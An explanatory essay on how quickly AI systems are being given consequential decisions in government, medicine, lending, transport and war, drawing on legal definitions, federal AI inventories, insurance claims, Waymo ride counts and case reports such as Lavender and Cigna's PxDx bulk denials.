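# How fast AI systems are taking over consequential decisions, and the evidence for rapid takeover

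## What it means for an AI system to take over a decision

AI systems help decide, and in some places decide, who gets a loan, a job, hospital treatment or a welfare payment. Armed forces use them in war, and AI companies use them in research on AI itself. How fast people hand over such decisions is a separate matter from how fast the systems improve. A company can release a better model overnight, while a benefits office may need years to change its procedures before any model settles a claim. The spread of a technology's use through firms, institutions and society, as distinct from its invention, is called diffusion.

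People who think AI is escaping human control need to know how fast AI systems are taking over decisions, because that determines how long institutions have to keep or regain a say in them. Some of these people expect a singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving machines outrun human ability to predict or control what follows. People who think AI isn't escaping human control need to know the pace just as much, because their view depends on humans still making the decisions that matter, and a person's signature on a form is weak evidence that the person made the decision.

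### Which decisions count

A consequential decision is one that is hard to reverse or that has a legal or similarly serious effect on people, such as a decision about a loan, job, medical treatment, benefit, arrest or military strike. Lawmakers define the term more narrowly, and they differ most over how large a part a machine must play in a decision before their rules apply.

The EU has the strictest test for whether a system has taken over a decision. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if a contract needs such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, equates "automated"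 with the absence of human intervention. Read literally, the word "solely" excludes every decision in which an official plays some part, however small.

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) tells US federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. It classes an AI system as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, access to credit or public services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. This test applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so having an official approve the output does not exempt a system. The memo does not cover banks, private hospitals, or AI inside national security systems. It also doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, which excludes an old eligibility program that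 refuses benefits by a fixed formula, even if it turns away many claimants.

Colorado sets the lowest threshold of the three. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The state's earlier law, from 2024, required a "substantial factor", as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The new law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, but not arrests or military strikes. It also exempts fraud prevention, advertising, content moderation and tools that merely summarise a file for a human reader without scoring or recommending anything. The last exemption is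 harder to justify than it looks, since what a summary omits can decide a case. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to the law firm Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

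Suppose a loan officer rejects an applicant after weighing a machine-generated credit score, three payslips and a phone call. Colorado's test covers the decision if the score affected the outcome. The "principal basis" test probably would not cover it, and the "solely" test almost certainly would not. Anyone counting AI decisions at that office could get three different totals, depending on the definition they used. None of the three definitions covers an AI company's choice of which model to train next, though that choice may be very hard to reverse.

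### How much of the decision goes to the machine

Delegation means having an AI system make part or all of a decision. Suppose a cleaner with two part-time jobs applies for help with the rent and forgets to attach a payslip.

At the lowest level of delegation, the system advises. When a cleaner applies for benefits, it estimates the cleaner's income from tax records, flags a missing payslip and shows both to a caseworker, who reads the file, phones the applicant and decides. At the second level, the system proposes a decision and a person must approve it. It drafts a refusal because the income is over the limit, but the letter isn't sent until the caseworker approves it. At the third level, the system acts and a person can reverse the decision. It sends the refusal the same night, and the caseworker can undo it if the cleaner appeals or a spot check selects the file. At the highest level,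 the system acts alone. It sends the refusal, and nobody in the office has the power or the means to reopen the claim.

The biggest step is from officials approving the system's decisions before they take effect to officials reversing them afterwards, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. If approval is required, nothing happens to the applicant until an official acts. Without that requirement, a refusal stands until someone, often the applicant, acts to change it. Rent is still due on the usual date, so a refusal may lead to an eviction, which the office can't reverse even if it reverses the refusal.

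*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents on a five-step scale by the role left to the user. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The paper illustrates the scale with a single agent whose model, tools and job (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same throughout. A user who is an operator plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant comments while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

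Since the model never changes in this example, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. This matters for any estimate of speed because a benefits office moves from advice to automatic refusals only when someone decides to change the procedure. A better model may well make that decision more tempting, but it does not change the procedure by itself.

The two scales match poorly. The operator, collaborator and consultant roles are finer divisions of the cases where the system advises or proposes. "Approver" is looser than the level at which a person must approve, because the agent stops only for some actions. An agent working through 500 rent claims might send 480 letters without asking and seek approval for the other 20. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent could reliably tell which of its actions are consequential. Their scale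 has no equivalent of the level at which a person can reverse a single decision, since an observer can only shut the whole agent down. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an action may be approved without any human involvement. The four levels are the better guide for a welfare claim because they classify the decision itself rather than the workflow around it.

### Deciding in name and deciding in effect

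Both scales describe what the procedure allows a person to do, but not what the person does with that power. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Under this distinction, a person can keep formal authority while real authority belongs to whichever other person or machine's judgement settles the outcome.

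In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss is informed, the boss picks. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, because overruling it blindly would risk something worse. The boss's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

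where B is the payoff from the boss's favourite project, α is the fraction of it that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of getting informed. The middle term is the interesting one. With probability (1 − E)·e the boss signs and the subordinate decides.

The same model applies when the boss is a caseworker and the subordinate is a recommendation system. If the caseworker properly reads one file in ten (E = 0.1) and the system produces a recommendation on every file (e = 1), the caseworker signs every decision, but the system's recommendation determines 90 percent of them. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in benefits offices. Signing unread files can be sensible when the caseworker has no time and the system is decent. This differs from automation bias, the tendency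 to follow a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong.

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that the responsible person rejects or changes. Two offices can have the same override rate even if only one has handed its judgement over to the system by leaving most files unread. If a caseworker would disagree with the system on one file in ten but reads only a tenth of the files, the caseworker overrides 1 percent of the recommendations. A colleague in another office who reads every file and disagrees on one in a hundred also overrides 1 percent.

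The analogy with a human subordinate has limits, because much of the 1997 model concerns how to motivate a subordinate with private interests, and software has no career to advance. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) still applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that sets the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the sign-off. Park also considers the vendor, which has no counterpart in the older theory. In an experiment with two-option business decisions, Park compared an open model before and after alignment training, in which the vendor tunes a model toward chosen values. After training, the model was much less able to switch its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Some of the judgement behind the cleaner's refusal may therefore come from the vendor, a company that nobody in the benefits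 office has dealt with.

The EU's highest court considered the role of credit scores in lending decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would meet future payments, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The decision was formally the bank's, but a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, questioned whether a score is a decision at all, and noted that the judges relied on the German court's account of how lenders use it. Whether a decision counts as "solely" automated therefore now depends partly on evidence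 about practice, which is hard to get.

Under Colorado's law, "meaningful human review" requires a trained reviewer with authority to override, who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Consumers can ask for this review only after an adverse outcome, and only as far as it is commercially reasonable.

### From what AI can do to what people hand over

Many figures about AI taking over work don't measure delegation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) sorts them into four layers, each roughly contained in the one before: what AI could technically do, what existing tools make available, what people are observed to use, and what they delegate by building AI into a structured workflow. For example, a language model may be able to approve repeat prescriptions, a software firm may sell a product that does this, and a doctor may try it. The clinic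 has delegated the task only when it routes its requests through the system.

AI systems are used for fewer tasks than they could help with, and they take the decision in fewer still, so figures for capability or use give at most an upper limit on delegation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use of Claude covered 33 percent. "In theory" here means that a model, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time a task takes, which is a much weaker standard than being fit to take the decision. Authorising drug refills had the top feasibility rating, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The company suggests legal constraints, software requirements and human checking as reasons for such gaps.

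Even the 33 percent figure does not measure delegation. Lee and colleagues point out that writing a prompt takes almost no effort, so the same log entry can come from idle curiosity or real dependence. They instead built an Agentic Adoption Index from the instruction files that people write to configure agents for recurring tasks. The index ranks occupations but does not give the share of work delegated. These files are better evidence of intent than prompts are, but they don't show how often the agent runs, and the people who publish them are mostly technically skilled early adopters. The files also describe tasks, and many tasks, such as formatting the refusal letter, involve no consequential decision.

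However, Anthropic's figure covers only one company's models, so it misses work that people give to rival systems. The layers also nest only within one kind of technology. For example, a credit score like SCHUFA's can decide many loan applications without appearing in any chatbot log.

### Three meanings of "fast"

People who call the takeover fast may mean that AI systems already make a large share of some type of decision, that the share is rising quickly, or that the rise is speeding up. Any of these can be true without the others.

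Growth is often expressed as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If a share starts at s₀ and doubles every T years, after t years it is s₀ × 2^(t/T). For example, two agencies might each make a million decisions a year. In the first, AI settles 100 of them, or 0.01 percent, and the number doubles every six months. In the second, AI settles 400,000, or 40 percent, and the share rises by two percentage points a year.

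| | First agency: doubles every six months | Second agency: gains two points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 (0.01%) | 400,000 (40%) |
| After 1 year | 400 (0.04%) | 420,000 (42%) |
| After 3 years | 6,400 (0.64%) | 460,000 (46%) |
| After 6 years | 409,600 (about 41%) | 520,000 (52%) |

For the first three years, AI use at the first agency grows very fast but affects hardly any claimants. The second agency adds more AI decisions in its first year than the first adds in three. Short doubling times still matter, as the bottom row shows, because most of the change comes at the end if the pace holds. Whether it holds is an empirical question, but it can't hold forever because a share can't exceed 100 percent.

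"Speeding up" can mean that the yearly gain is growing or that the doubling time is shrinking, which is a much stronger claim. The first agency's share rises by more percentage points each year, but its doubling time stays constant. One reading can show a high share, and two can show a rise, but showing that growth rates are increasing takes at least three readings of the same quantity under the same definition. An agency that changed its definition from "solely" to "materially influences" between readings would record a jump without having changed how it handles any claim.

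## What official records and counts show

Measuring how fast AI is taking over decisions requires counting the same thing at least twice, and the counts are more credible if they don't come from someone selling the system. Few records of AI decisions meet both conditions. Governments mostly count AI systems instead of decisions, the published studies of American insurance claims stop in 2023, and the best-known figures on driverless taxis come from the company that runs them. Growth in these records ranges from almost none over a year or two to a doubling in three months.

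### Registers of government AI

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of AI, under an order that President Trump signed in December 2020 and a later statute. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides what goes on the list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report each use's name, the problem, the system's outputs, the stage of development, the start date, the vendor, and whether the use is "high-impact" under the "principal basis" test of Memo 25-21. For a high-impact use that is fully deployed, the agency must also report whether it tested the system, whether it monitors it and whether people can appeal.

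There is no field for how many decisions the system affected or how often staff rejected its output. Each entry counts as one, whatever the system's reach. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a model, in use since 2017, that identifies the 0.1 percent of veterans at highest risk of suicide so that staff can contact them. That model counts as one entry, as did a tool that sorted IT trouble tickets.

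The list leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. Agencies may also report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and ranking incoming email, unless a particular use is high-impact. A few lines may therefore cover widespread chatbot use. An OMB official told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

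In 2025, 41 federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI. That was 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). These figures imply about 2,130 uses in 2024 and a little over 700 in 2023, so the total rose by roughly 1,400 in 2024 and 1,500 in 2025. Taken at face value, the counts show steady growth rather than acceleration.

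The reported growth also depends on the starting count. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the growth in 2025 as 105 percent because it starts from an early count for 2024 of 1,757, before later entries raised the total. For 2023, MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* gives 757 uses, somewhat more than the Brookings ratio implies. The total also rises as more agencies report their uses, with 21 reporting in 2023 and 41 in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, avoided that problem by tracking the same 11 agencies, whose uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025).

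NASA's listed AI uses rose from 18 to 425 in a single year. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research uses it used to leave out, and that its strategy and actual use had not changed much. NASA's added entries account for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase in 2025. Without NASA, the total still grew by about 50 percent, though some of that growth may also come from better reporting.

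Many entries describe systems that are not yet in use or no longer in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The remaining 338 entries fall under none of these stages. Fewer than a third of the 3,611 entries are known to be in full operation. Global Government Forum reports 1,818 uses as "deployed or piloted", which matches AI Analytics' counts only if it includes all 338 unclassified entries.

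VA's AI inventory grew much faster than the number of uses in operation between 2024 and 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the inventory went from 227 entries to 367, while uses in operation rose only from 130 to 138. Seventy-two of the 367 were retired uses, which agencies must keep on the list for a year. A VA official told Congress in January 2024 that 40 uses were operational, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), so the number in operation more than tripled within about a year before rising by 6 percent. Part of the earlier jump may be a difference in counting, because the figure of 40 comes from testimony and the 130 from the inventory.

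The high-impact entries matter most for delegation, but the definition of high-impact changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 agencies flagged uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. In 2025 they flagged only uses whose output was the "principal basis" for a decision. The number of flagged uses rose from 351 to 445, while their share of the list fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. Brookings matched more than a thousand entries across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 85 percent kept the label. Agencies dropped it from 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of those 32 cases, they dropped it because the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

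Another 110 entries in 2025 fall into a new category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Including them would bring the flagged share to about 15 percent, which suggests that most of the apparent decline comes from the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said that it is much easier to determine whether a system is part of a decision-making process than whether it is the principal basis. Agencies apply the test unevenly. VA flagged 215 of its 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services flagged 2 of 447, although its list includes tools that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes.

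Information on appeals has become scarcer. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), by the federal chief information officer, reported that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses in the 2024 list had an established way to contest the outcome or opt out of the AI. AI Analytics counted 16 with one among the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 list. The answer is blank for 317 of the 445, and OMB requires one only for uses in full deployment, so the drop doesn't show that agencies abolished hundreds of appeal routes. But even among deployed high-impact uses, more than 85 percent lack some of the mandatory information on safeguards, according to Brookings.

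Britain's public register has more useful fields but fewer entries. Its template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers how often officials use a tool, how it fits into the decision and what human review takes place. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In November of that year, the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since then. The register held 33 records by January 2025, according to a House of Commons Public Accounts Committee report published that March. Departments were writing up systems they already had, so a growth rate calculated from those two dates would measure the pace of record-keeping rather than adoption.

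### Diagnoses without a doctor

Insurance claims are a better source, because each one is a request for payment for a service to one patient. American doctors bill with procedure codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains, and some of the codes exist only for AI. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts such software by how much of the work it does. Assistive software detects relevant data and augmentative software measures or analyses them, but a doctor or another qualified professional must interpret the results of both. Autonomous software draws the clinical conclusion itself, without a professional having to interpret anything. The AMA's example of autonomous software is code 92229, for images of the retina.

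Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In an autonomous exam, clinic staff photograph the back of the eye, the software decides whether disease is present, and the clinic refers patients who test positive to an eye doctor. The eye doctor can overturn a false positive, but if the software misses disease, the error usually stands until the next exam. Clinics therefore delegate the decision more fully when the software finds no disease.

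The code came into force in January 2021. *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (Sylvia, 2024) summarises a study in JAMA Ophthalmology of records from 62 healthcare organisations, covering nearly 5 million patients with diabetes. Use of AI exams rose by about 1 percent by 2023, from 58.0 to 58.6 per 100,000 of these patients. Only 3,440 patients had ever had one, and more than 80 percent of them lived in the South. Remote imaging as a whole grew by 90 percent between 2021 and 2023, so lack of demand for remote eye screening doesn't explain the low use of AI exams, and clinics that took up remote screening mostly left the diagnosis to people.

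Software that leaves the interpretation to a doctor spread much faster. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026) counted AI services billed to private insurance. These rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, doubling about every 14 months. Roughly three quarters of the services over the whole period used a single type of product, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan and which the AMA classes as augmentative. Only about one eligible patient in 1,900 had received any AI service.

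Two counts of AI use in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, differ by a factor of ten for 2023. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, a report by the consultancy Manatt, counts 4,135 claims and encounters for AI services in 2018 and 157,956 in 2023, a doubling about every 11 months. MedPAC (2025), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, found 14,000 uses of the heart-scan software in 2023 and no more than 570 under any other AI code. The commission looked only at hospital outpatient departments in traditional Medicare, whereas Manatt also included private plans, which many beneficiaries choose, and doctors' own claims. Manatt's total also contains a spike in the third quarter of 2023 that may come from a Mayo Clinic trial of software for reading electrocardiograms rather than from a change in routine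 care.

Insurance claims also show that far more medical AI devices are approved than are widely used. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, searched 16 billion claims up to June 2023, by which time US regulators had cleared more than 500 medical AI devices. Only two applications, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims. The second works autonomously, so delegating a whole diagnosis was among the first uses to reach any scale, but its rate of use then hardly changed. Cost and awkward clinic routines may partly explain this. Since all these counts end in 2023, they are weak evidence about the language models that clinics use in 2026.

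### Prior authorization and prescriptions

In January 2026 the US agency that runs Medicare began a six-year pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, with rules on how much of a decision can be delegated to AI. The pilot covers prior authorization, an insurer's agreement before treatment that it will pay, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to screen requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The software can support a quick approval, but a licensed clinician has to make any decision to refuse.

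On paper, the machine proposes a refusal and a person approves it. The payment scheme works against careful review, because the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on care that doesn't meet its rules. A clinician who works for such a company and has a few minutes per file is in much the same position as the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that the clinician's employer also profits from refusals. The pilot has a start date but no earlier measurement for comparison, so it doesn't yet show how fast AI is taking over these decisions. Private insurers have used algorithms to deny claims for longer, but what is known about this comes mostly from lawsuits.

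In January 2026, Utah announced that it was letting an AI from Doctronic renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, continuing treatments that a clinician had already chosen. On October 5, a second pilot began, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

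For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews the decision afterwards. By then, a patient may have used the cream for several days, so a correction means telling them to stop. After the 500th patient, the physician checks a weekly sample, so doctors never see most of the prescriptions.

Within a few hundred patients, the pilot thus moves from having physicians approve prescriptions beforehand to letting them reverse prescriptions afterwards, and the AI comes close to acting alone in the cases that aren't sampled. Oversight in the last stage can also loosen without any change in the rules. If the sample were 20 prescriptions a week, a physician would see one in five at a weekly volume of 100 and one in a hundred at 2,000. The stakes are limited because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments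 that patients put on their skin, and few mistakes with those are hard to reverse.

Utah's first pilot covered prescription renewals, and its second, nine months later, covered new prescriptions. Two permits are too few to calculate a growth rate, but they show that a government can quickly change how much it delegates to AI once it wants to.

### Driverless taxis and automated underwriting

The clearest count of full delegation comes from driverless taxis. They make decisions in traffic without human approval, and some of those decisions can't be undone. Remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck, but they don't steer it through each junction. Each paid ride therefore counts as one completed handover, which isn't necessarily true of an entry in a government register.

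Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it had passed 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. By February 2026 it reported more than 400,000. The first doubling took about three months, the second six and the third about a year. These rounded figures imply that Waymo added roughly 17,000 weekly rides every month throughout the period. The growth was large and sustained, but closer to linear than exponential. Extrapolating from the three-month doubling in 2024 would have given millions of weekly rides by early 2026. The figures are the company's own, though California's Public Utilities Commission also collects trip data from operators, which provides a check that most AI usage figures lack.

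Mortgage lending shifted to automated assessment a generation earlier. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most ordinary American home loans from lenders, each introduced a program that assesses applications. A loan officer enters the applicant's income, savings and debts, and the program adds the credit report and returns a recommendation within minutes. If the recommendation is favourable, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac will accept the loan as long as the details prove correct. Otherwise, the file goes to a human underwriter, who may still approve it.

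Mortgage lenders keep the formal decision on each application, but they have a strong reason to follow an automated system that determines whether they can sell the loan. Since 2018, federal rules have required most larger mortgage lenders to report which automated system they used, what it recommended, and the outcome of each application. This makes American mortgages one of the few areas where outsiders can compare automated recommendations with final decisions across millions of cases. These systems didn't need language models or, at the start, even machine learning in the current sense. A count of decisions handed over to "AI" since 2022 would leave out this earlier shift in mortgage lending.

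### The series compared

The table puts the records next to each other. The levels are those of the procedure on paper.

| Series | Level of delegation | First reading | Latest reading | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI uses, all stages | Mixed | Just over 700 (2023) | 3,611 (2025) | Fivefold, with changed reporting rules |
| US federal uses flagged as higher-risk | Mixed | 351 (2024) | 445 (2025) | 27%, under a narrower definition |
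| VA uses in operation | Mostly advises | 130 (2024) | 138 (2025) | 6% |
| UK algorithm register | Mixed | No new departmental records (February to November 2024) | 33 records in all (January 2025) | Reflects late registration |
| Autonomous retinal exams, per 100,000 diabetic patients | Acts alone when the result is negative | 58.0 (2021 at the earliest) | 58.6 (2023) | 1% |
| AI services billed to private insurance | Mostly advises | 335 (2018) | 6,939 (2023) | About 21-fold |
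| Medicare prior-authorization pilot | Proposes refusals; a clinician decides | Six states (January 2026) | No second reading | None to calculate |
| Utah prescribing pilots | Moves from approval beforehand to sampling afterwards | One (January 2026) | Two (October 2026) | Too few to calculate |
| Waymo paid rides per week | Acts alone | 50,000 (May 2024) | Over 400,000 (February 2026) | Eightfold |
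| Automated mortgage underwriting | Proposes | Launched in 1995 | Lenders report results since 2018 | No comparable early count |

Growth has no simple relation to how much of the decision is delegated. Driverless rides, where the machine has full control, grew eightfold in under two years, while autonomous eye exams did not grow. In medicine, the fast growth was in software that leaves the conclusion to a doctor. The two largest proportional increases, in driverless rides and billed AI services, started from very small bases, like the first agency in the earlier example of doubling times.

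### Unregistered use and unread files

All these records depend on someone filing them. When GAO audited the federal lists for 2022, it recommended that fifteen agencies correct theirs. Brookings points out that the 2025 inventory omits AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that insurance claims miss software without its own billing code, including programs built into scanners or a hospital's record system. Neither kind of record shows when an official pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot and follows its suggestion. Missing entries make the records understate how much AI is used, but their effect on the trend is uncertain. The records understate the speed of adoption if unregistered use is growing, but overstate it if agencies are catching up on listing old systems, as NASA and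 the British departments did.

It is even harder to find out whether people really review AI recommendations before approving them. In early 2026 VA's press secretary told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that the appropriate staff always make decisions about patient care. This may well be true, but the department's inspector general had just reported that its health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inventory can't show whether it is true, because it doesn't record how long clinicians spent on a recommendation or how often they rejected one.

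Even an override rate would need a second figure, such as the share of files the reviewer opened or the share of planted errors the reviewer caught. The American mortgage data come closest because they record both the recommendation and the outcome, but they don't show whether the underwriter read the file.

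## Case reports from war, insurance, welfare and hiring

Official counts almost never include how long a person spent reviewing a machine's recommendation before approving it. Whistleblowers, leaked documents and lawsuits have supplied that figure, or something close to it, for a handful of systems. These systems range from machine learning on surveillance data to simple arithmetic, in one case dividing a number by 26.

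### Lavender and the 2026 strikes on Iran

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham's report on an Israeli military system of that name, based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. By their account, Lavender took in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, including whom they contacted and how often they changed phones or addresses. It rated each person from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and so did their homes. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

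The army had previously reserved strikes of this kind for senior operatives and required officers to build a case against each one (Fortune, 2024). About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged about 90 percent correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women.

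That check can catch a mistake only if Lavender has marked a woman, so it misses male rescue workers and men who share a militant's name. The officers said that Lavender made both kinds of error. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, though being listed did not always lead to a strike.

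The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces may attack. The military also denies using AI that identifies terrorist operatives, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It told The Washington Times (2024) that such systems are "merely tools for analysts" and that analysts must examine each target independently.

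Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each target even under an order to examine targets independently. But their account contradicts the military's denial that any AI system identifies operatives. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. The 20-second figure is an officer's recollection, and no published log confirms it. Still, the officers were describing their own conduct, and the military itself acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

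Even on the officers' account, Lavender had no authority to strike. It proposed names, and an officer approved them. Other software signalled when a target had come home, and people chose the bomb and dropped it. On paper, this is the level of delegation at which the system proposes and a person must approve. The software increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military's targeting division had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and, with AI, produced 100 a day.

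Officers' time is limited, so the more targets a system produces, the less carefully they can review each one. A team with 40 hours of reviewing time a day can spend four hours on each of ten targets, but only 20 seconds on each of 7,200. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal scholars' blog Opinio Juris, quotes the researchers Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems serve to expand the number of targets rather than to refine the choice among them. If the number of reviewers stays the same as targets increase, the time spent on each target shrinks even if nobody gives the machine more authority.

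The US military's use of AI in 2026 raises the same issue, but there is less evidence about the human review. In March the Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that included Anthropic's Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that month that his forces were using AI tools. He said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

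Both statements can be true, but neither includes how long an officer spent on each target, which is the figure that matters most here. The strike reports are therefore good evidence that targets were produced faster, but no evidence that machines had the authority to strike. A Financial Times column, republished in The Straits Times as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, expresses doubt about how much control people can exercise when finding and hitting a target takes minutes or seconds.

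### Cigna's bulk denials

The best evidence of how long reviewers took comes from internal records of the American health insurer Cigna, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained in 2023. The records concern a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the diagnosis, and the software checks the pair against a list of combinations that Cigna accepts. Cigna pays if the pair is on the list and otherwise sends the claim to one of its medical directors, who are doctors, to refuse.

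Former employees said that the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse 50 claims. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average pace.

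The system also led Cigna to refuse claims it would otherwise have paid. An ordinary medical refusal needs a nurse and a doctor and can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small bills. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, told ProPublica that the list removed this obstacle. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had until then paid for without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, and this one new entry on the list changed thousands of decisions a year without any doctor changing their judgement about a patient.

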